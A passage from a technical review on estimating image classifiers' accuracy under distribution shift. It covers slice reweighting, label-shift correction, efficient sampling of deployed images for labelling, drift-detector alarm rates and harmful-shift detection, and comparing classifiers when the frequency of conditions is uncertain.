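With one slice, Mandoline is the same as frequency weighting. If 1% of test images and 30% of deployed images are blurred, blurred images get a weight of 30 and sharp ones 0.71. The estimated error is then 0.3 times the error on blurred images plus 0.7 times the error on sharp ones. Mandoline is more useful when several slices overlap, since nobody has to decide how to divide a picture that is both dark and noisy between the two slices.

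Chen and colleagues compared it with weights fitted to a neural network's features. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

| Method | Faces (ResNet-50) | Online comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 |
| Classifier that tells the two sets apart | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
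| Least-squares fitting | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 |

Only the face test uses images. A network labelled faces as male or female, and blurry pictures made up 1% of the labelled set but 30% of the simulated deployment. Accuracy was 97.5% on sharp pictures and 91% on blurry ones. Two of the standard methods did no better than using no weights.

This was an easy test for Mandoline. The researchers created the shift by changing the share of blurry pictures in an existing dataset, so blur was equally harmful in both sets. Every picture, including the "deployed" ones, also came with a blur label. A developer with real deployed pictures would need a blur detector, whose mistakes would affect the weights. In the test on online comments, rough keyword searches worked about as well as the stored labels, but blur may be harder to detect than the word "woman".

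The sentence-pair test is closer to real use, because the two datasets came from different sources and the slices captured only part of the difference. Mandoline's accuracy estimates for eight language models put 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the right order. The three misordered pairs were all among the top three models, whose accuracies were within about a point of each other.

### Slices that miss the real shift

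In a harder test, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In every deployed example, the second sentence reused words from the first. Chen and colleagues began with a single slice for such pairs, and the estimated accuracy was off by 16.9 points. The slice corrected for how common these pairs were, but not for how often the second sentence followed from the first. It didn't follow in only 1.7% of such pairs in the original labelled data, compared with half in deployment.

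Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's own uncertainty gradually reduced the gap to 5.9 points. A final slice, from a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart, reduced it to 0.6 points. This last gain depended on a favourable set-up in which the researchers had moved 1% of the deployment examples, with their labels, into the labelled set. The classifier learned to pick out exactly those examples, so the final estimate came largely from a small labelled sample of deployment.

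The same problem can arise with images. Suppose fog appears in 10% of both test and deployment images, but is thicker in deployment, where the classifier's error on foggy images is 40% instead of 20%. The slice frequencies match, so every weight is one and the estimated error is two percentage points too low. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of Mandoline's estimate, with a separate term for differences the slices miss. More images reduce the random error but not this term.

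### Class frequencies

Class frequencies are the easiest to estimate without labels. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows why they matter using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. The example assumes a mix of 57% cats and 43% dogs for photographs taken in Germany, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

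No new detector is necessary, because the classifier already sorts pictures by class and the test set shows how often it confuses them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use both facts. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels as $i$, $q_j$ the unknown share of class $j$ in deployment, and $\mu_i$ the share of deployed pictures that the classifier labels as $i$. Then

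$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,q_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = C^{-1}\mu$$

Suppose a classifier labels 85% of dog pictures and 5% of other pictures as dogs. If it labels 40% of an app's pictures as dogs, the true share is (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or about 44%. The method extends the earlier correction for a single-condition detector to any number of classes.

The method works only if every deployed class appears in the labelled data and the confusion matrix $C$ has an inverse. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, their columns in $C$ are equal and no inverse exists. If it can barely tell them apart, the inverse exists, but *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that it can magnify small errors in the matrix. Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows as $C$ gets closer to having no inverse.

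The strongest assumption is that pictures of each class look the same in deployment as in the test set. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays in the months after August and 5% in January. If it finds 60% of cases and gives a false alarm on 0.04% of other patients, which fits the earlier rate, the formula gives a true rate of 8.3% for January. But the formula would also give 8.3% if the disease rate hadn't changed and a new X-ray machine had raised false alarms to 4.9%, because the detector would still flag 5% of X-rays.

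*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares Lipton and colleagues' method with a maximum-likelihood one. The maximum-likelihood method starts with the class shares in the training data and uses them to adjust the classifier's probabilities for each deployed picture. It then averages these probabilities to get new shares and repeats until the shares stop changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) considers the two methods the state of the art among those that work on a finished classifier's outputs. It adds that such methods need a reasonably accurate classifier, an assumption that later papers rarely mention. Lipton and colleagues' method tolerates an inaccurate classifier in principle, as long as the matrix has an inverse.

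### Testing at a realistic prevalence

The RARE25 challenge shows how much the class mix can change a score. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports results from 11 teams whose classifiers looked for early neoplasia (abnormal growth) in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it (12% of the total). Because neoplasia is much rarer in routine check-ups, the organisers also computed scores at a ratio of 100 images without neoplasia to 1 with it. They chose this ratio as the expected prevalence rather than measuring it in the clinics.

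The main score was the share of flagged images that show neoplasia when the classifier finds 90% of cases. The winning team scored 32% on the full test set but 3.5% when images without neoplasia outnumbered those with it 100 to 1. No team scored as high as 4% at that ratio.

The mix of images accounts for nearly all of this drop. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the share of cases found and $F$ the share of healthy images flagged, the score is

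$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

A score of 32% at a prevalence of 12% implies that $F$ is about 27%. With the same $F$, the formula gives 3.3% at a ratio of 100 to 1, close to the published 3.5%. In 1,000 routine images, the classifier would find nine of the ten cases and raise about 250 false alarms.

Prevalence also affected one of the rankings. When Jaspers and colleagues averaged the share of correct flags over all levels of $R$, the winning team came first on the full test set, but a team from the University of Tokyo came first at 100 to 1. The winning team's main score was the highest at both ratios, as the formula would suggest, because with $R$ fixed at 90%, the classifier with the lowest $F$ scores highest at any prevalence.

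Correcting the class mix is not always enough. The Tokyo team measured how often its classifier ranks a random image with neoplasia above a random one without it. It did so about 95% of the time in cross-validation on the training images but 77% of the time on a separate development set. Reweighting the two classes could not have predicted this drop, because the measure doesn't depend on prevalence. The images themselves probably differed, for example between hospitals.

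### Sampling deployed images by their content

Labelling some deployed pictures avoids these assumptions. Several methods try to match the precision of a random sample with fewer labels.

Test images can be sampled according to the classifier's confidence. In their 2019 work on operational testing, Li and colleagues divided images into three groups: the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the last 10%. They took only 20% of their labels from the most confident group, then weighted each group's result by its share of all the images. On MNIST, this reduced the variance of the estimate to between 20% and 38% of the variance with random sampling. But for networks trained on data with swapped digit labels, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as with random sampling.

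This loss is predictable. If confidence is unrelated to mistakes, the variance relative to random sampling is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25$$

A classifier's confidence is least reliable after a distribution shift, when developers most need a new estimate. Labeling images from each group in proportion to the group's size is safer but saves less labeling.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed cross-entropy sampling, which chooses a small set of images that resembles the whole collection. They measure resemblance using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, with each neuron's range divided into 20 sections. The method starts with 30 random images. It then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to the whole collection's. It repeats these two steps until the labelling budget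 runs out.

The estimate is the unweighted share of mistakes in the sample. Li and colleagues argue that it is unbiased because the sample matches the collection. However, it would be unbiased only if the match were exact and pictures with the same neuron outputs were selected at random. The program matches only approximately, one neuron at a time, and the estimate can't be corrected because nobody knows each picture's chance of selection.

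In their experiments, cross-entropy sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On ImageNet, it needed 57% as many for VGG-19 and 47% as many for ResNet-50. On low-resolution copies of the same images, the figures were 47% and 44%, so the method still worked under that shift. With 180 labels, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy was a little over two percentage points.

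### Looking for mistakes and correcting for it

A representative sample from an accurate classifier contains few mistakes, and developers want mistakes to learn from. They can oversample suspicious pictures if they know each picture's chance of selection. Suppose there are $N$ deployed pictures and each draw selects picture $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ (here a chance of selection, not a prevalence). If $z_i$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator after $n$ draws is

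$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

It is unbiased because the selection probabilities cancel. The expected contribution of one draw is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\frac{z_i}{N\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

which is the true error rate, provided that every picture has some chance of selection.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 images look suspicious, and a developer draws 50 images from that group and 50 from the rest. The developer finds 15 errors among the suspicious images and one among the others, so the raw error rate is 16%. In the formula, each error on a suspicious image counts as 0.2 and the other error counts as 1.8, so the estimate is (15 × 0.2 + 1.8)/100, or 4.8%. A second error among the ordinary images would have raised the estimate to 6.6%.

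*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) uses this principle in a method called DeepEST. The method draws the first image at random. For each later draw, with probability 0.8, it uses earlier picks to guide the choice, favouring images that have low confidence or are far from the training data. Otherwise, it draws at random. A version of the formula above corrects each step.

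The table shows their results with 200 labels, using the version of DeepEST that combines confidence and distance. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Precision" is the variance of random sampling divided by that of the method, so 2 means random sampling would need twice as many labels to match it.

| Dataset and true accuracy | Mistakes found at random | Mistakes found by DeepEST | Precision of DeepEST | Precision of cross-entropy sampling |
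|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 24.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 108.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each figure comes from 30 repetitions, so precision values between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance. DeepEST clearly saved labels on MNIST, where mistakes are rare and tend to come with low confidence, but not on CIFAR-100, where the network made many confident mistakes. Since DeepEST draws at random only a fifth of the time, an unexpected mistake can count as up to five mistakes and move an estimate based on 200 labels by as much as 2.5 points.

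A version that uses only confidence found more mistakes, up to 32 times as many as cross-entropy sampling. The paper's summary reports 5 to 30 times as many, but on CIFAR-100 even this version found only 2.4 times as many.

### How many labels the methods save

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. Stratified sampling gave the most consistently precise estimates, ranking among the top three methods for precision in 22 of 24 comparisons. It sorts images into ten groups by confidence or a similar measure, labels more images from large and varied groups, and weights each group's error by its known size.

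Simple random sampling made the top three in half of the comparisons. For image classification, cross-entropy sampling and DeepEST never made the top three. On MNIST, most methods did not differ significantly. *DeepSample* doesn't report a general saving in labels, and its results give little reason to expect a large one. The clues may also be less reliable in practice, because the "deployed" pictures in these tests came from the same datasets as the training pictures.

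The comparison also supports the suspicion that cross-entropy sampling is biased. With 800 labels on CIFAR-100, its samples contained 270 mistakes on average, while random samples contained 315, so it estimated an error of about 34% instead of 39%. For one of the three classifiers, its estimates were further from the truth with 800 labels than with 50, which shouldn't happen with an unbiased method.

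Sampling can reduce the number of labels needed even further when errors are rare and easy to predict. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide images into groups and, within each group, oversample those that seem likely to be misclassified. For a network with 1% error on MNIST, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 900 random ones. For a network with 19% error on CIFAR-10, they were worth about 160, no better than oversampling without groups. They prove that their estimator is unbiased, but warn that the gain can disappear if the signals used to predict errors are poor.

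### What a random sample settles

In a random sample of deployment images, each condition appears about as often as it does in deployment, with the same range of severity and in the same combinations, even if nobody has thought of it. The classifier's error rate on the sample therefore estimates its frequency-weighted error, so nobody has to identify the conditions or count them. With 500 labeled images and an error rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

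Comparing two classifiers can take even fewer labels. A picture that gets the same answer from both adds equally to both error rates, so only the pictures on which they disagree need labels. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of 3,000 random pictures, labelling those 180 gives the difference between their error rates to within about 0.9 percentage points.

A buyer who has one deployment and can afford labels therefore doesn't need frequency weights. But if 1% of pictures show dense fog, a sample of 500 labeled pictures will include only about five of them. That is too few to estimate the error rate in fog, which may matter greatly for safety. The overall error rate also doesn't apply to a site with different weather, and before launch there are no pictures from the deployment to sample.

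When someone needs a prevalence, the same sampling methods can estimate it by recording whether each image shows the condition instead of whether it was misclassified. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) compares how common an enlarged heart is in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40. It combines a trained model's predictions with a limited number of labels, concentrated where they help most. With this method, the labels were as useful as nearly three times as many chosen at random.

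## Detecting when the deployment distribution changes

The two security cameras in the earlier example had the same prevalence of blur over a year, but the distribution changed at only one of them. An operator who knows how often such changes happen and how long they last can decide how often to check the system.

Drift detectors are programs that look for these changes. The number of alarms a detector raises in a year is an unreliable estimate of how often harmful shifts occur, because it depends heavily on the detector's settings and many detectable changes don't make the classifier perform worse.

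### From images to an alarm

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested a procedure that later studies of medical images also use.

The operator first chooses a reference window, a set of images that represents normal operation. If the window is fixed, alarms can continue for as long as new images differ from it, so a detector with a reference from July might raise alarms all winter. If the window moves forward in time, an alarm marks a recent change, and another may follow when conditions return to normal. A detector that uses the previous week as its reference might miss the gradual arrival of winter.

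The program then reduces each image to a short list of numbers. These can be features from a neural network or the classifier's own outputs, such as the probability it gives each class.

Next, a two-sample test compares the numbers from the reference window with those from a new window. For a single number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

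Here $F(z)$ is the share of images with a value of at most $z$. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses all the numbers together to measure whether images resemble others in their own window more than those in the other window. Either test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both windows came from the same distribution.

The program raises an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold $\alpha$, often 5%. If it tests $K$ outputs separately, it can use $\alpha/K$ for each, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$.

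Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, such as added noise, rotated images and missing classes. Testing each of the classifier's output probabilities separately worked best overall. This method detected shifts that affected every image 64% of the time with 100 images and 84% with 1,000. When a shift affected only 10% of images, the rates were 25% and 54%, rising to 66% with 10,000 images. If dense fog went from 1% of images to 2%, its frequency weight would double, but a general-purpose detector could easily miss the change.

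### One episode, many counts

Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures a day and a program normally flags 5% of them as blurred. For 20 days the share rises to 7%, then it returns to 5%. A monitor raises an alarm whenever the share in a window is significantly above 5%. The table gives the expected number of alarms in a year, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Window | Threshold | False alarms | Alarms during the 20 days | Total |
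|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 days | 5% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 days | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The same episode produces between 4 and 34 alarms. Longer windows and stricter thresholds bring the number of alarms closer to one, but they miss short changes. If the rise had lasted a single day, the daily test with the 0.1% threshold would have detected it 44% of the time, and the five-day test only 4% of the time.

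Merging repeated alarms helps if the dates of the real changes are available. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm within a set time after a change as a true detection, further alarms in that period as repeats, and all others as false. This requires dates that benchmark makers have but operators don't. An operator could instead treat alarms on consecutive days as one event. But in the second row of the table, each of the 20 days has only a 44% chance of an alarm, so days without an alarm would split the episode into about five events.

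A known false alarm rate makes the total number of alarms easier to interpret. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes a detector by its expected runtime, the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. Separate daily tests with a 5% false alarm rate have an expected runtime of 20 days. Many detectors, however, test a sliding window after every new image. Successive windows share nearly all their images, and the chance of a false alarm varies over time. Cobb and colleagues found that the usual ways of setting thresholds can make the actual runtime far longer than intended, which delays the detection of real changes. They use simulations to set thresholds that keep the false alarm rate constant. An operator with such a detector can tell whether 34 alarms are more than chance would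 produce, but not which of them are real.

Some widely used detectors have no such calibration. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no change in the data. The population stability index, which compares histograms against a fixed threshold, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150 and on 1.6 days with 200. An index with ten bins averages about $9/n$ by chance alone for $n$ records. With 50 records that is 0.18, just under the usual threshold of 0.2, and Singh monitored 14 columns. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days out of 30.

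### Chest radiographs before and after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real distribution shift with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest radiographs of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network classified each radiograph for 14 findings.

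They compared four ways to detect a change. One tracked the network's performance, mainly by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without that finding. A program extracted the labels for this method from the radiologists' reports. The other three methods needed no labels and applied MMD to features from an autoencoder, to the network's 14 outputs, or to both together.

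To detect shifts during the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving 30 days between them, and moved both periods forward through time. The combined detector signalled the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, so one wave produced two detectable changes. The first change had two causes, because a new pattern of lung damage appeared just as fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. AUROC stayed roughly level throughout.

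A stable AUROC doesn't prove that the change was harmless, because AUROC can stay the same when a finding becomes more common, even if the number of mistakes rises. Kore and colleagues also averaged AUROC over the 14 labels, none of which was COVID-19. In simulated shifts, scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

The main comparison between detectors also comes from simulations, in which the researchers replaced part of a 4,000-image window with images from one type of patient. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the network's outputs alone did nearly as well. The combined detector reacted when images from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the window, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This may be partly because young adults were only 6% of patients, so the replacement nearly doubled their share, while the share of older patients rose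 from 62% to 73%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors reacted more readily to extra inpatients, the largest group, than to extra outpatients.

Window size also mattered. With 4,000 images, the combined detector reacted when images from men replaced 40% of the window, but with 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1. The dataset averages about 4,000 images a month, so even this large provider would need about a month to fill the larger window. A change that lasted a week would be mixed with three weeks of ordinary images.

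### Aerial photographs and the choice of model

The number of detected shifts also depends on which classifier supplies the features. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. All three lost accuracy, but by different amounts.

| Network | Accuracy before and after the shift to AID | Accuracy before and after the shift to UCMerced |
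|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

They then divided the new photographs into windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and ran eight detectors from two software libraries on features from each network. Detection rates generally rose with window size. For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift in most windows of 16 images, while the Hellinger distance rarely did until the windows were larger. A detector's performance could also vary with the network or dataset. A drone operator could therefore record a different number of shifts after replacing the classifier, even if the landscape stayed the same.

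The measure of success covers only shifted windows, so a detector that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%. The measure needs an accompanying false alarm rate.

Almansour and Tonguz also tested six methods that judge each image separately, which could in principle measure the share of images a shift affects. When set to catch 95% of shifted images, the methods wrongly flagged between 83% and 88% of ordinary ones. Correcting the flagged share for these mistakes, as in the formula for ungradable retina images, would multiply any error in that share by at least eight.

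### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises a classifier's error $R$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses:

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) > R_{\text{ref}}(f) + \varepsilon$$

Their method needs labels, which may arrive late. It computes a lower bound on the new error that holds at all times with high probability, so the operator can check after every image without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. In a test on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten percentage points, motion blur and an added zigzag line were not consistently harmful, but moving the digit within the picture was, even though it looks like the mildest of the three changes to a person.

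Tests for any difference between two datasets can raise alarms over trivial differences. Rabanser and colleagues got an alarm when they compared MNIST's training and test sets, because people had written the sixes slightly differently, but this did not harm the classifier.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separate three properties of a shift. It is detectable if a test can tell shifted images from unshifted ones, task-relevant if it changes the classifier's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance. They applied ten kinds of artificial change to chest radiographs, such as blur, brightness and rotation, each at three strengths. Two networks classified the images for five findings. For each network, one monitor tested the internal features and another tested the five outputs, both using windows of 200 images and a 5%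 threshold.

The feature monitor raised an alarm in 58 of the 60 combinations of network and change, and the output monitor in 31. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm in only one or two of every 30 tests. An operator who installs the feature monitor can therefore record nearly twice as many shifts as one who installs the output monitor.

The researchers also built changes that could not affect the classifier. The last layer of each network computes its outputs as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of internal features. If $\delta$ is chosen so that $W\delta = 0$, then

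$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$$

and every output stays the same although the features have moved. The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six changes of this kind, and the output monitor for none. The feature monitor was correct that the distribution of features had changed, but its alarms had no bearing on the network's accuracy.

Badea and colleagues measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1). They tested how well each monitor's signal predicted this rise for kinds of change it had not been fitted to. Estimates based on the average change in predicted probabilities were off by 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. Signals from internal features did no better than guessing the average. For loss of AUROC, however, a feature signal predicted best, and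 the average change in probabilities did worse than guessing. Whether an alarm indicates harm therefore depends on how performance is measured.

The shifts improved calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, in 22 of the 60 combinations. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all but two combinations, so at least 20 of its 58 alarms accompanied an improvement in calibration. Counting its alarms would therefore have greatly overstated how many shifts harmed calibration.

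A lack of alarms from the output monitor doesn't prove safety either, because it detected three of the six cases in which the researchers deliberately moved all five outputs. Both networks were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Two better networks gave similar results, with 57 alarms from the feature monitor and 36 from the output monitor, and the same split on changes that could not affect the outputs. All 30 changes were artificial, so these rates don't indicate how often a hospital would get harmless alarms.

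### Estimating harm without labels

Without labels, a monitor has to estimate the classifier's mistakes indirectly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict which inputs the classifier will get wrong, and raises an alarm when the share of high-risk inputs grows. The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by risk, but its ranking must remain roughly correct after the shift.

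Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models instead. In their method, D3M, the classifier's last layer learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. For $m$ images, the program draws $K$ sets of predictions from this range and compares them with the classifier's usual predictions $\bar y_i$. It records the largest disagreement rate:

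$$\phi = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}$$

The developer first repeats this many times on ordinary images to learn how much disagreement is normal. In deployment, the program raises an alarm if $\phi$ exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from ordinary images. The developer doesn't need to keep the training data or label the new images.

The table shows how often three methods detected two shifts that reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 contains new pictures collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals. Detectron, an earlier method, also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training at every check.

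| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 20 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 20 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 5% | 12% | 38% | 87% |
| Detectron | 54% | 83% | 100% | 96% |
| D3M | 45% | 74% | 93% | 99% |

At a 10% false alarm rate, the test on outputs did about as well as chance on CIFAR-10.1. D3M did much better, though its results varied between runs. D3M also raised few alarms when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to hospital records in which patients changed over time but accuracy barely fell.

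Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. If every plausible version of the classifier gives the same wrong answer on a new kind of image, disagreement stays low and the shift goes undetected. D3M also gives only a yes or no for each window, so it can't replace measuring the error.

### What a log of shifts would need

To turn alarms into a usable rate, an operator has to investigate them and record each confirmed shift once. The record needs a start date, a duration $D_j$, the share $s_j$ of images affected and the rise $\Delta_j$ in the error on those images. If the system receives equal numbers of images every day for $T$ days, the shifts together add

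$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_j D_j\,s_j\,\Delta_j$$

to the average error. Here is an invented log for one camera over a year.

| Start | Shift | Duration | Images affected | Rise in error on them | Added to the year's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Lens out of focus | 18 days | 100% | 35 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 May | New software alters colours | 236 days | 100% | none | none |
| 6 November | Spell of fog | 6 days | 30% | 20 points | 0.1 points |

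The camera had three shifts. Two were harmful, and one of those caused nearly all the damage. The log also connects the two meanings of "how often", because $D_j s_j/T$ is the prevalence that shift $j$ contributes. This is 4.9% for the blur and 0.5% for the fog, and these figures can serve as frequency weights.

The operator can't fill in most of these columns from alarms alone. An alarm often comes some time after a shift begins, so someone has to look back through stored images to find the start. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of chest X-ray software, kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period, so they could not reanalyse its image quality or the software's outputs. Labelling a random sample of images from the shift gives the share affected and the error. The operator should also label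 some images from periods without alarms, because shifts that the detector misses would otherwise never enter the log.

Other records can reveal the cause. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17 radiology programs were monitored at the Mayo Clinic, most of which outline organs or process images rather than classify them. Weekly counts showed that two programs had stopped running entirely. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to the scans, so the scans no longer reached the program and a detector that compares images would have had none to check. Another program failed more and more often during 2024, which Cook and colleagues traced to the large images and thin slices from new CT scanners. Individual error reports had looked unrelated until the team compared failures by scanner model and image size.

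Even a complete log gives an imprecise rate if shifts are rare. If harmful shifts occur independently at a constant rate, observing two in one year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every four years to seven a year. Combining logs from many similar cameras would narrow this range, but a software update or a foggy week can affect all of them at once and should then count as one event.

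## Comparing classifiers when the frequencies are unknown

A count or a log gives a range for each prevalence, and a buyer choosing a classifier before launch may have only rough guesses. The choice can still be clear if one classifier does better under every set of weights that fits the evidence.

### Ranges instead of exact weights

Suppose an evaluator knows only that the share $w_i$ of images in condition $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, counting ordinary images as one of the conditions. If $e_i$ is the classifier's error in condition $i$, its highest possible expected error is

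$$\max_w \sum_i w_i e_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad l_i \le w_i \le u_i,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and its lowest is the minimum under the same limits. This is a small linear programme, and anyone can solve it by hand. Set every weight to its lower limit, then give the remaining weight to the conditions with the highest errors, filling each to its upper limit before moving on to the next.

We can compare two classifiers by replacing $e_i$ with the gap between their errors. The table shows this comparison for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 in an invented photo app. A positive gap means ResNet-18 makes fewer mistakes.

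| Condition | VGG-19 minus ResNet-18 (points) | Possible share | Mix that most favours VGG-19 | Mix that most favours ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −2.6 | 75–95% | 95% | 75% |
| Pixelation | 15.8 | 1–10% | 1% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 5.5 | 2–15% | 2% | 14% |
| Motion blur | 2.4 | 1–10% | 1% | 1% |
| Fog | −2.5 | 0–5% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall gap** | | | **−2.2** | **0.4** |

These ranges leave the choice open, but measuring how often pixelation occurs could settle it. If a hand count lowered the upper limit for pixelation from 10% to 4%, VGG-19 would be ahead by at least 0.3 points under every remaining mix.

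Separate error ranges for the two classifiers would hide this result. With the lower limit for pixelation, VGG-19's error lies between 29.4% and 37.2% and ResNet-18's between 31.5% and 38.1%. The ranges overlap because both errors rise when more images are corrupted, but VGG-19 has the lower error for any given mix of images.

*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on visibility in AI-generated answers, uses the same pair of linear programmes. It distinguishes a range that reflects uncertainty about a real, unmeasured mix from one that covers several legitimate priorities. More data can narrow only the first. The paper also allows for sampling error by replacing each condition's result with the lower or upper end of its confidence interval, which matters when an evaluator has only a few dozen foggy photographs.

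### Conclusions that hold for any mix

Sometimes the evaluator has an estimate of the share $p$ of corrupted images but no idea which corruptions they show. The mix that is worst for the classifier with the lower clean error puts every corrupted image in the condition where its rival has the largest lead, $b_{\max}$. If its own lead on clean images is $a$, it has the lower total error whatever the mix, as long as

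$$p < \frac{a}{a+b_{\max}}$$

ResNet-18's largest lead over VGG-19 is 15.8 points, on pixelation, so VGG-19 is the better choice whenever fewer than about 14% of images are corrupted, whatever the mix of corruptions. Rounding in the published figures could move this limit by about one percentage point either way. No value of $p$ guarantees that ResNet-18 is better, because VGG-19 is also better in fog.

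Hendrycks and Dietterich's results include five pairs of networks in which each network is better than the other on something. The same calculation gives a guarantee for each pair. Batch normalisation, in the third row, rescales the signals inside a network during training.

| Better on clean images | Rival | Lead on clean images | Rival's largest lead | Share of corrupted images below which the first always wins |
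|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | AlexNet | 1.7 | 20.6 (JPEG) | 8% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 15.8 (pixelation) | 14% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ResNet-18 | 4.4 | 3.6 (pixelation) | 55% |
| VGG-11 | AlexNet | 12.5 | 5.0 (pixelation) | 71% |
| VGG-19 | AlexNet | 15.9 | 1.4 (pixelation) | 92% |

A buyer who knows only that most images are clean can already decide three of the five.

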